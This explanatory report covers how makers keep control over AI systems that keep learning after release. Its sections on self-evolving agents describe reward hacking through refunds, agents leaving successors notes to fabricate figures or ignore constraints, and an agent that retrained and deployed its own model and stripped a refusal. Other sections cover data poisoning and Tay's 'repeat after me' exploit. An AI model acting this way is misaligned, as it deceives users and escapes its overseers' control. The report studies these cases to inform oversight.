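# Manufacturer control over the safety of AI systems that keep learning from users and crowds

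## What it means for a manufacturer to control a system that keeps learning

A learning system is an AI system whose behaviour changes after release because of data it receives in use. Examples include a chatbot that its maker retrains on users' ratings, a driver-assistance system that takes in recordings from cars on the road, and a hospital program that its vendor refits to data from last year's patients.

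Most manufactured goods do not behave like this. A company designs a kettle, tests samples and sells copies that match the samples. If the handles start to melt, the company can work out which batches have that handle and ask for them back. The safety tests stay valid because the kettle in the kitchen is, wear aside, still the kettle from the laboratory. Software loosened this arrangement long ago, since a company can send out an update overnight, but for ordinary software the company's own programmers write the update. In a learning system, people outside the company supply part of the change: customers, strangers who post online, now and then an attacker. The manufacturer designs the process of change without writing each change. Its control, in the practical sense, is its ability to keep the product safe all the same. (European liability law uses the phrase more narrowly, for a manufacturer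 that makes or approves a change or is able to supply updates.)

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, each of which sets how strongly one small unit of the network acts on another. The model learns when training adjusts these weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Most companies stop adjusting them before release, and a model whose weights stay fixed between releases is called frozen. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and argues that the freeze matters more than people notice. When a government institute tests a frozen model for dangerous abilities, its report is useful because users then get the same model that the institute tested.

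### How a released system changes

Suppose a company sells a phone app that identifies mushrooms from photographs and marks each one edible or poisonous. Users can confirm or correct the answer. The company can let the app improve in several ways.

A manufacturer can retrain its system by saving up corrections for a month, training a new model on them and testing that model before it replaces the old one. Every round produces a checkpoint, a saved version of the model that the company can test, release or restore. The interval can be much shorter than a month. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer about every five hours. Shorter intervals still produce checkpoints but leave less time to test them.

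A company can also use online learning, which adjusts the model's weights as each user interaction arrives, with no separate release step. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant built this way. After six months of use, its weights differ from the ones that evaluators tested, and nobody can say which of a million interactions made it a new version. Engineers can save checkpoints, but these are the only fixed versions, and by the time one has been tested, users are already on a later one.

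In a third design, the weights stay fixed and the app stores notes about each user, for instance that she picks in birch woods and wants no Latin names. The app gives the model these notes along with her next question. Transformer compares such a memory to a file attachment. The company can test a version of the model and restore it later. The notes differ from user to user, so testers have never seen most of the combinations of model and notes in use. But anyone with access can edit or delete a note, and the company can keep old copies.

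Live look-up, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, also keeps the weights fixed. When a user asks a question, the app fetches a page from a foraging website and bases its answer on that page. The model still has a version, but the website's owner can change the page at any time, and the company cannot restore the earlier page unless it kept a copy.

Even a frozen model with neither notes nor look-up can behave slightly differently over time because the software around it changes, so a version number for the weights does not fully identify the product. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises customers that the weights behind a given model name never change. It adds that the company changes the software that routes requests, the safety filters and the procedure that picks the words of an answer, and that this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour.

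### Four abilities

In practice, a manufacturer needs four abilities to control the system: to choose what it learns from, to test a change before it reaches users, to notice harm, and to undo the change. Any of these can fail while the others work. A company may keep every old version of its model, for example, but never hear that a user fell ill. The table below applies the four abilities to the mushroom app. Its last row covers a further design, in which each phone trains its own copy of the model.

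| Design | Choosing the data | Testing first | Noticing harm | Undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining | Experts can check corrections before training | Full tests on the finished checkpoint | All users share a version, so complaints add up | Put the old checkpoint back |
| Online learning | An automatic filter, written in advance | Only the starting version | The fault may have shifted before anyone looks | Return to the last saved checkpoint and lose all learning since |
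| Notes about the user | The user supplies them | The note-taking mechanism, not each user's notes | A fault may appear for one person only | Edit or delete the note |
| Live look-up | A list of permitted sites | The model, not tomorrow's pages | A log can show which page misled the app | Block the page |
| Learning on the phone | Rules for learning; the company may never see a photo | The starting version and the learning procedure | Mostly when a user reports it | Reset the phone to the released version |

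The choice of data matters most where the weights change. If a few pranksters confirm photographs of death caps as edible, they are committing data poisoning, which means planting data so that a system trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. A mycologist who reviews every correction involving a deadly species would catch this, and a filter might if its author foresaw the trick. Well-meaning users can also do damage. In another scenario from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, users push back when the coding assistant refuses a request, many of them for legitimate reasons, and the system updates on whatever leaves users satisfied. Over thousands of conversations, it refuses less and less without anyone attacking it. This is a thought experiment, but the effect requires only a training signal that rewards agreement.

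The standard tool for testing before release is the regression test, a fixed set of checks that the company runs on each new version to catch behaviour that has got worse. For the app, it might be two thousand photographs of poisonous species, none of which a new version may mark edible. The test is necessary even when the new data look harmless, because of catastrophic forgetting. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes this as a model becoming less proficient at old tasks as it learns new ones. Forgetting can affect safety too, because a model's trained caution is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so training on a month of new alpine species could weaken the app's caution about death caps.

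With online learning, the company can test the system on the same photographs every hour, but only after the system has already changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also warns that a system that learns from everything will learn from its tests, and may get better at passing them without getting safer. A company can avoid this by testing a saved copy with learning switched off, but the result then describes the copy rather than the system that is still learning.

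All four abilities are hardest to maintain when the app learns on the phone, but companies have a good reason to design it that way, since the user's photographs never leave her device. Suppose she regularly gives the app a wrong correction about one brown mushroom, and her copy adapts. The company did not choose that lesson, could not have tested the result, and will not find out unless she or a doctor gets in touch. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) expects that this kind of learning would produce at least as many models as users, and thinks that control would pass from the developers, who know most about the models, to people far less able to test them. Still, the company could have each phone run the two thousand photographs after every round of learning, return to the previous weights if the app labelled any death cap edible, and report only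 the score. That would restore some of the company's ability to test and undo changes without sending it the user's photographs, but it would cover only dangers that the company thought of beforehand.

### Where drift comes from

The company notices harm after release partly by routinely collecting and reviewing complaints, accident reports and performance figures, which regulators call post-market monitoring. Finding the cause is harder. Drift is any change in a system's performance or behaviour after release, and it can start in three places, which need different repairs.

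A frozen model can give worse answers as the world around it changes, for example when a poisonous species spreads into a new region or a new phone camera makes browns look redder. @IT's *「作って終わりのAI」だから失敗する*, a Japanese article on running AI in business, describes how models decline in this way as data and users' habits shift. It adds that teams that do notice the decline often respond late, because collecting and preparing data for retraining takes time. Going back to an earlier version doesn't help, since it is just as out of date.

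An update can also change the model. This drift is the easiest to identify if the company kept the old checkpoint, because it can run the same photographs through both versions and compare the answers. It can also run an A/B test, giving each version to a different group of users and comparing the results.

The most awkward drift comes from the system's own effects on its data. Many users of the mushroom app will trust it and tap "confirm" without checking. When the app is wrong, these unchecked confirmations still enter the next training set as evidence, so the new model gives the same wrong answer with higher confidence and more users confirm it. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs alter the data it later learns from. The usual warning signs can mislead here, because the share of answers that users confirm rises while the answers get worse. To detect the problem, the company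 needs data from outside the loop, such as specimens that an expert identified without looking at the app.

### Rollback, recall and removal

A rollback replaces a released version with an earlier one. If the company kept the earlier checkpoint and runs the model on its own servers, it can do this in minutes. A recall is a formal safety correction or withdrawal of a product in use. To recall a kettle, the company has to get it back or at least mail the owner a new handle, but a software recall may require only an update, which may be a rollback. Neither is the same as removing one bad item from a model the company wants to keep.

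Say the pranksters' photographs went into the March retraining and the company discovers them in June. It can restore the February checkpoint, which never met those photographs. But February's model also lacks the species added in April and the fix for blurred pictures made in May. If the company would rather keep the June model, it finds nothing in it to delete. Training works in small steps, roughly

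new weights = old weights − η × g(old weights, x)

where x is a training example, g gives the direction in which the model's error on that example rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. One photograph nudges a great many weights slightly, and the same weights carry everything else the model can do. Nor can the company simply add the March steps back on, even if it recorded them, because every step in April and May started from weights that the March steps had already moved. The bad photographs helped to shape all the later lessons.

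If a system learns without changing its weights, the company can easily correct it by deleting the note or blocking the page. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to correcting a reference, and editing the weights to brain surgery, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. In November 2026, Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* still described removing one fact from a model's weights without damaging the rest as an open research problem. The dependable but laborious method is to go back to the February checkpoint and retrain on everything since then except the bad photographs. The company can do this only if it kept the data and knows which items were bad, and an online learner may have discarded each example after using it. If the company rolls the model back but leaves the photographs in its files, the model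 will learn from them again at the next monthly retraining.

Some designs make the problem smaller. Low-rank adaptation, a common technique, adds a small set of new trainable weights to a frozen base model. Transformer compares these weights to a sticky note in a cookbook. The company can remove the whole set, but it still cannot remove just one thing the system learned through it.

### Chatbots in late 2026

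The leading chatbots mostly run on fixed models, though the systems around those models change. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no AI company had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, though Cursor was already updating Tab, a narrower coding model, several times a day. A year later, the products still come in separate versions. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists that month's releases from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each under its own model name. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has a knowledge cutoff of June, so it can tell a user about events in October only if it looks them up or the user supplies the information. These model names are for software developers who pay per request. Companies publish less about what runs behind their consumer apps and when it changes.

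Memory does change continuously. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of facts, saved mostly when a user asked. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn on past chats. In June 2026, OpenAI began to release a stronger version that updates its notes as time passes, so that in August a note about a trip planned for July says the trip has happened. Users can read and correct a summary of these notes, which gives them a real way to undo what the system has learned, although the summary doesn't include everything stored.

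Researchers are working on models that would change their own weights while in use. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes SEAL, which has a model write its own training material from new input and then learn from it. S&P Global (2026) reports on an NVIDIA method that updates weights while the model reads. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026), the paper behind Google's sleep framework, starts from the premise that existing models cannot learn continually. In the framework's "wake" phase, the model holds new information in short-term components. In the "sleep" phase, it stops taking input, moves selected information into long-term weights that were previously unused, and then practises on examples it generates itself. Google also calls this last stage dreaming, but it changes the model's weights, whereas OpenAI's dreaming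 rewrites notes.

Google has not yet applied this method to a chatbot that learns from the public. Search Engine Journal notes that Google tested it on small open models rather than Gemini, used documents rather than conversations, and announced no product. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that businesses will first keep adopting cheaper and more reversible kinds of learning, such as memories and revised instructions that a person approves, and will let weights change routinely only where the work is valuable and the feedback clear. If a design like Google's reached users, the moment of sleep would matter a good deal for safety. A false fact is easy to correct while it is in temporary storage, but sleep moves it into the weights, and people outside the company would not know when that had happened.

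## Systems that choose what they learn from: NELL and self-training agents

False facts were already becoming part of a system's permanent knowledge in 2010, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL). The program read web pages around the clock, picked out what looked like facts, and used them to learn how to find more. Unlike the mushroom app, which learns from corrections its users send in, NELL found its own material to learn from, and nobody reviewed most of it beforehand. It was a research project with no customers who could be harmed, and its team counted its mistakes and published the counts.

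### How NELL taught itself

*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes a 67-day run of NELL. The researchers listed 123 categories, such as cities, birds and baked goods, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. They supplied 10 to 15 correct examples, called seeds, for each category and relation. NELL then worked in a repeating cycle.

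One component of NELL searched two billion sentences for phrases that tend to surround known examples. If "mayor of" often comes before the names of known cities, other names that follow it become candidate cities. A second component ran web searches for known examples and looked for more in the lists and tables on the resulting pages. A third examined features of words such as their endings and capital letters. A fourth looked for rules, for example that an athlete in the NBA plays basketball. Another program then promoted the best-supported candidates to what the team called beliefs, and the components retrained on the larger set.

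A candidate passed the gatekeeper if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with less confidence. For text patterns the probability was

1 − 0.5^c

where c is the number of accepted patterns that had picked out the candidate. One pattern gives 0.5, three give 0.875 and four give about 0.94, so a candidate needed either four patterns or a second component on its side.

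The search component best fits the phrase "chooses what it learns from". It used NELL's existing beliefs as search terms, so those beliefs determined which pages NELL read next.

By the end of the run, NELL had 242,453 beliefs. People judged 100 random beliefs from each third of the run to estimate precision, the share of beliefs that are correct. The last column below is the estimated error rate multiplied by the number of new beliefs.

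| Rounds of the cycle | New beliefs | Estimated precision | Implied wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 32,700 |

Each estimate came from a sample of 100 and could be off by up to about ten points, which is too little to explain a fall from 90 to 57. Some of the decline occurred because NELL learned the easy facts first, which left rarer and harder ones for later rounds. But Carlson and colleagues also found that NELL's mistakes led it to make further mistakes.

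Accuracy varied widely around this average. Of the 14 categories and relations that the team examined separately, most stayed very accurate, and every sampled entry in the scientist category from the last period was correct. But accuracy for card games fell from 40% to 20% to zero over the three periods. The web is full of casino spam, and NELL filed phrases like "deposit casino bonuses free online list" as card games. In the last period it added 2,472 of them, over four times as many as in either earlier period. Someone tracking only the number of new beliefs would have thought that one of the least accurate categories was doing well.

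### How cookies became baked goods

The best-documented single error began with a correct belief, that cookies are baked goods. On the web, the word also means the small files that sites store in a browser, and many pages explain whether cookies are enabled in a particular browser. The pattern component learned from these pages that "X are enabled in" was a sign of a baked good. The pattern then picked out "persistent cookies", which are browser files that stay on the computer after the user closes the page. The word-form component had meanwhile learned that phrases ending in "cookies" are very probably baked goods. Both components therefore classified persistent cookies as baked goods, and the gatekeeper promoted this to a belief.

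The team had wanted components that make independent errors. If two components are each wrong one time in ten, and their errors are independent, both are wrong only one time in a hundred. Here both had learned from the same word, so the second component's agreement added little. Once NELL accepted the belief, it became a training example for the next round, where it could support more patterns from pages about browser settings.

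Semantic drift is a feedback loop in which labelling errors build up until a category no longer means what its seeds meant. It is hard to police because the seeds were right and the web pages were truthful.

NELL had a defence, which the team called coupling. The developers declared that certain categories exclude each other and that each relation may link only certain kinds of thing. If NELL had already classed something as a city, it could not also class it as an emotion, and the known members of one category served as counterexamples for the other. This works only where the competing category exists and has members. Persistent cookies presumably got through because NELL had not already classed them as computer files. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015), a retrospective by the same team, describes the same problem with the category for machine learning authors.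 NELL kept adding computer scientists from other fields, and the team proposed adding those fields as categories.

People played a small part in 2010. After every ten rounds, someone spent a few minutes reviewing the rules that the fourth component proposed. They approved 92% and rejected the rest, including a rule that would have labeled blogs in the media sector as New York newspapers. But only 1,914 of the 242,453 beliefs came from that component working alone. Nobody reviewed the text patterns, including "X are enabled in", which a person could have rejected in seconds. The 2010 version also never withdrew a belief once it had promoted it.

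### What the corrections did

The later NELL could remove beliefs, and it received far more human help. By November 2014 it had completed 886 rounds and held about 89 million beliefs, 2 million of them with high confidence. People had sent it 85,088 corrections, about one for every thousand beliefs. Most corrections came from team members at first and later from visitors to its public website.

Because NELL's stored beliefs fully determined its state, Mitchell and colleagues could test whether it was improving by rebuilding ten versions from different points in its history. In the mushroom app example, this corresponds to having kept checkpoints. They ran all ten versions on the same web text and judged some 11,000 of the results by hand. The newest version did best, with 85% of its most confident new predictions correct. The version from round 166 also did well, and was more accurate than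 the versions from the next few years. The team attributed this to a burst of human attention that ended around then, since nearly a third of all the corrections had arrived in the preceding 67 rounds.

The 57% and 85% figures do not show that NELL had recovered, because the first came from a random sample of everything promoted and the second from the top ten predictions for each category or relation. Particular errors also kept spreading despite the higher average. For example, NELL had learned to classify phrases ending in "layer" as positions in a sports team, so it counted "cloud layer" as one.

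Mitchell and colleagues drew a more general lesson, which I think matters beyond NELL.

A learner can check whether its beliefs agree with each other and with what it reads, but it cannot check whether they are true. NELL's mistaken belief about "persistent cookies", for example, agreed with everything else it had. Mitchell and colleagues leave open the question of under what conditions a learner that grows more consistent also grows more correct.

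### Agents that alter themselves

NELL only stored facts, whereas an AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as running commands, editing files or answering customers. If an agent learns something wrong, it can act on it. Agents that change themselves are spreading but are not yet standard. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes them as moving from research prototypes into deployed systems, but *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that most agents still don't change after release and repeat the same failures until people ship an update.

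In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how self-improvement affects the safety of AI agents. They compared the agents' behaviour before and after the agents changed their own memory, weights, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps in which an agent calls its model).

The memory result is the most striking because the model's weights never changed. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked through a standard set of software bugs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped fix them. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the notes but only 54.4% with them, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

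In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about fifty rounds and then suddenly went wrong. According to the logs, it had granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and from then on treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. This is reward hacking, or raising a score in a way the designers did not want. Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models of the time 40 prepared cases with misleading records of past success. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of the cases. One medical assistant offered a gunshot victim reassurance and deep breathing. The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the figure measures how easily a bad memory misleads a model and is little evidence of how often agents would acquire one. Without any memories, the models made none of these errors, which suggests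 that deleting the memories would undo the damage.

Changes to the weights were more gradual and harder to reverse. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Every model the researchers tested became less safe after this training, and in one run that they measured every ten steps, safety fell throughout. Safety fell even when the self-made data contained nothing harmful. This looks much like catastrophic forgetting, a concern with any retrained model, except that here no person had picked the training data. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

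Agents that make their own tools also often created security risks when they reused them. In 25 test cases, an agent might write a small program for a harmless job and later reuse it where security mattered. Across eight models, 65.5% of the later jobs were unsafe, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent skipped a check when using it. Agents were even worse at vetting other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, and the most cautious model rejected only 7.28% of them. An instruction to assess safety first raised this to 69%.

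An automatic search for better coding results produced a workflow that also made the model less safe. In this workflow, the model writes three answers and picks the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step favored more detailed answers, which are often more dangerous when the request is harmful.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist better, but similar trouble with notes has appeared since. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had sometimes passed on bad instructions in the summaries they write during long tasks so that a fresh copy of the model can carry on. According to Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia rejtélyes üzeneteket hagyott az utódainak* (2026), a Hungarian news report, one agent that lacked data for a financial spreadsheet left its successor instructions to make up plausible numbers and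 admit it only if the user asked. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Revealed Six 'Concerning' Cases of Its AI Going Rogue* describes an unreleased model that wrote itself a new persona and a note to ignore its constraints. The successors seem to have ignored the most extreme messages, though in at least one case a successor obeyed. OpenAI's monitoring detected the problem. Because the summaries were text, the company could search its training data for others like them, and it found 27 that urged the next copy to get round its rules. It says it has fixed the problem.

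### Retraining as a repair

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security firm Irregular on 16 September 2026, describes an agent that changed its own model's weights without being asked to. The model was open-weights, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it. It powered both an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language and the coding agent that maintained the application. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and that it should fix this, but did not mention training. The agent traced the fault to the shared model, retrained it and put the new version into service, both for the application and for future copies of itself.

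Irregular gave the agent access to the weights, the training tools and the release path, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. Agents proposed retraining more often when they had this access, and less often when the application offered an obvious fix. They also failed fairly often to complete the update.

The side effects are more worrying. A retrained model could repeat private-looking data that the researchers had planted, without access to the original files. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes a further test in which the researchers had trained the model to refuse questions about made-up competitors, and the agent's repair removed the refusal. The refusal was trivial, but every service that shared the model lost it at once. The company that built the model would not know about any of this,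 because the agent changed a downloaded copy on someone else's machines.

A model can also change its weights without training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, some graded maths problems and a workspace for testing its edits. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that eight sessions under the stricter of two procedures produced three edits and five withdrawals. The best edit raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. Each session started from the original weights, so errors could not pile up as they did in NELL. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

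### Source lists, approval and spot checks

When a system chooses its own training data, the developer can no longer vet each item. NELL took on about 3,600 beliefs a day. A reviewer spending five seconds on each would have needed five hours a day, and the 10 to 15 minutes that Carlson and colleagues had in mind would have covered at most one belief in twenty. Whether the developer loses control altogether depends on what replaces that vetting.

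The easiest replacement is a list of permitted sources. It would have helped NELL with card games, where the errors came from casino spam, but not with persistent cookies, because the pages about browsers were legitimate. Similarly, a list of trusted software projects gives little protection if someone tampers with a listed project, unless the list names exact versions that a person has inspected. A model that writes its own exercises has no outside source to restrict.

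Approval before learning can do more, provided that people review the right thing. Rejecting the pattern "X are enabled in" would have blocked every item wrongly added as a baked good because of it, so reviewing patterns prevents more errors in the same time than reviewing facts. Likewise, a manager who read "refunds lead to high ratings" in an agent's notes would probably delete it. But review fails when the lesson looks harmless, as with the bug-fixing strategies. It fails badly when the lesson is stored in weights, since someone could read every coding exercise in a self-made training set and find nothing to object to.

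In that case, approval should apply to the finished model. Some self-improving systems already have the tools for this. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent of the same name that rewrites its own code, scores its new versions on tasks and keeps an archive of them, which makes rollback easy. However, the scores measure how well the agent does its job, and in experiments by Shao and colleagues, agents got better at their jobs while refusing fewer harmful requests. To catch such changes, an approval test also has to measure how often the model refuses harmful requests.

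Spot checks catch errors the system has already learned. A sample of a hundred beliefs was enough to show that NELL's precision had fallen to 57%, but a sample that size can easily miss rare dangers. If one belief in a hundred is harmful, a random sample of a hundred misses all the harmful ones about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Problems can also develop between checks. The customer-service agent went from safe to unsafe between two checks ten rounds apart, and a real company would have been paying out refunds in the meantime. Even when a check finds an error, deleting it may not keep it out. If someone had deleted "persistent cookies" from NELL but left the pattern in place, the next round could have added it again.

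When a system chooses its own training data, the manufacturer loses the most control if the system can also release the resulting model. Irregular recommends deciding in advance whether an agent may modify the model at all, and having someone evaluate and approve any new version before it goes into service. In its experiment, the agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the release path. If a person had controlled the release, users would have kept getting the old model however many new ones the agent trained.

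## Chatbots fed by public messages: Tay in 2016 and Grok in 2025

People who message a chatbot on a social network know that a machine is reading, see its answers within seconds and can adjust their next message. They can therefore mislead it deliberately, whereas the people who wrote the web pages that misled NELL did so by accident. Microsoft's Tay in 2016 and xAI's Grok in 2025 both posted praise of Hitler, and each ran for about 16 hours before its maker stopped it. Users dictated many of Tay's worst posts word for word, although people often cite it as a bot that the public taught to be racist. xAI says that Grok's model had not changed.

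### Tay's one day on Twitter

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016, as an experiment in conversing like an American teenager. Hobson, citing Tay's website, reports that the developers had built it from public data they had anonymised and filtered, and from text written by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Tay was also meant to keep learning after release by finding patterns in what users wrote and imitating them in later conversations, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019).

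Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11 a.m., a thread about Tay opened on 4chan, an anonymous message board. For almost six hours, its users baited the bot more or less at random and got little but some laughs. At about 4:50 p.m., someone discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, another user posted instructions on 4chan, with an example.

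From then on, anyone could make Microsoft's account publish a sentence of their choice. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows one user trying to get an antisemitic remark from Tay, which replied that it did not comment on such issues. The user then asked Tay to repeat an antisemitic remark, and it did. Tay also had a game in which it circled a face in a picture and added a caption, and other users sent it pictures of Hitler.

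Tay sent more than 95,000 tweets, about a hundred a minute, before signing off just after midnight. Microsoft deleted many of them. Snopes (2016) reports that almost a week later, staff accidentally switched the bot back on while working on it. Tay's successor, Zo, broke off conversations about politics and religion.

### How much Tay learned

Microsoft's explanation changed over two days. It first said that Tay gave inappropriate answers "as it learns" (The Verge, *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole*, 2016). A spokesperson then blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" (Spokane Public Radio, 2016). On 25 March, Microsoft admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack" in a blog post that did not mention the repeat function.

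Thomas first believed that the dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and come back in later conversations, but he withdrew this the same day because he could not find an example. The Verge also attributed many of the nastiest tweets to copying, but it found some that nobody had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". *Tay AI Chatbot*, an encyclopaedia article, adds that Tay answered "It was made up" when asked whether the Holocaust had happened.

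IEEE Spectrum takes the Gervais reply as proof that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. Thomas thinks it looks like the ordinary output of a program that joins phrases from a large body of text without understanding them, in which case Tay might have produced it on its first morning. To tell which is right, someone would have to go beyond the tweets and put the same question to a copy of Tay from that morning and a copy from that night, and only Microsoft could have done that. The tweets do show that Tay had not settled into a view, since within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and also wrote "i love feminism now".

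The strongest support for the learning account comes indirectly from Microsoft. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists Tay as an example of data poisoning, in which users exploited the feedback loop between their messages and Tay's training data. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reports that Microsoft drew on its experience with Tay for the catalogue. But the Tay entry gives no examples or figures and cites only Microsoft's blog post and the IEEE Spectrum article.

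Microsoft has not disclosed whether or how quickly conversations changed Tay, or what share of the offensive tweets users had dictated. Thomas suspected that the repeat function was left over from development and that quality control should have removed it. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* reports that he later matched the function to a rule in ALICE, an older open-source chatbot. He had no access to Tay's code, so the match is an inference. If it is right, Microsoft could have stopped most of the abuse by deleting one rule, and Tay would have had little to unlearn.

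### Grok's account of July 2025

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which in 2025 also owned X, formerly Twitter. A user who tags @grok under a post gets a public reply. Posts on X can affect that reply in several ways. xAI trains the model partly on X posts, so some posts have already shaped its weights. Grok can also search X and the web while it answers, and it reads the thread in which the user tagged it. Searching and reading the thread work like live look-up in the mushroom app, except that anyone with an X account can write posts that Grok may read.

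In June 2025 Musk also asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to train Grok on. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) found many falsehoods among the replies, such as a claim that second-hand smoke isn't real. It is not known whether Grok was trained on any of them.

On 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Over the holiday weekend, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation. The new prompt instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI released another update, which it later blamed for the posts that followed. The next day, Grok used an antisemitic catchphrase in replies to a troll account with a Jewish surname. It also named Hitler as the right person to deal with "anti-white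 hate" and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game villain.

xAI deleted posts, announced that it would block hate speech before Grok posted, and disabled the public account. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* notes that users could still chat with Grok privately. The company says it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July. The update stayed live for 16 hours, which means until about three in the afternoon, so Grok probably went on posting for three hours or more after staff knew.

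Late on 11 July the company published its explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. The fault lay "upstream" of the bot, in code that affects what the model receives. The update had brought back instructions that xAI had retired. Engineers ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see which ones matter, and traced the behaviour to three passages. These told Grok

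- to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct";
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply;
- to reply like a human and keep it engaging.

With these instructions in place, Grok matched the tone of a hateful thread when it should have refused to join in. xAI also found that the instructions strengthened any leanings users had already triggered in the same thread. Grok's own replies are part of the thread, so one bad reply could influence the next.

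By this account, the update did not change the weights. xAI removed the retired code, restructured the system around it and published the new system prompt.

### Doubts about the explanation

Several experts thought a change in training was more likely. Solomon Messing of New York University, interviewed for Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, said that relying on one line of the system prompt to hold Grok back would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, was confident that adding the "politically incorrect" line to rival chatbots would not have caused similar behavior. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist quoted in Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, suspected an early release of the next model, Grok 4. She called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids"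 and expected a real fix to require retraining.

All three spoke before xAI's full explanation, and Messing and thezvi were judging the instruction about political incorrectness, which anyone could read online. An instruction to mirror the tone of a thread explains the behaviour much better. thezvi also passes on reports that the public Grok misbehaved but the private one did not. Both probably ran on the same model, which suggests that the code and instructions around it caused the problem.

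But the 7 July update cannot be the whole cause. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that Grok had already written on 5 July that Jewish people dominate the leadership of Hollywood studios. According to a user whom thezvi quotes, xAI had also removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results about two days before the worst outbreak. If so, xAI had made Grok rely more readily on public text before the faulty update went out. Grok's better behaviour afterwards doesn't establish the cause either, because xAI introduced Grok 4 on 9 July, and outsiders cannot separate the effect of the new model from that of removing the code.

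In a 12 July post that Maginative (2025) reproduces, Musk himself wrote that hours of rewriting Grok's instructions had not solved the problem, and blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the large trained model under the product. His remark is compatible with xAI's account, because instructions can only draw on what the model learned in training. As Messing pointed out, a model that had never seen antisemitic text would probably not produce it. So the retired instructions can explain why Grok changed overnight, and the training data can explain why it was able to produce antisemitic text.

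### Removing an input and removing a lesson

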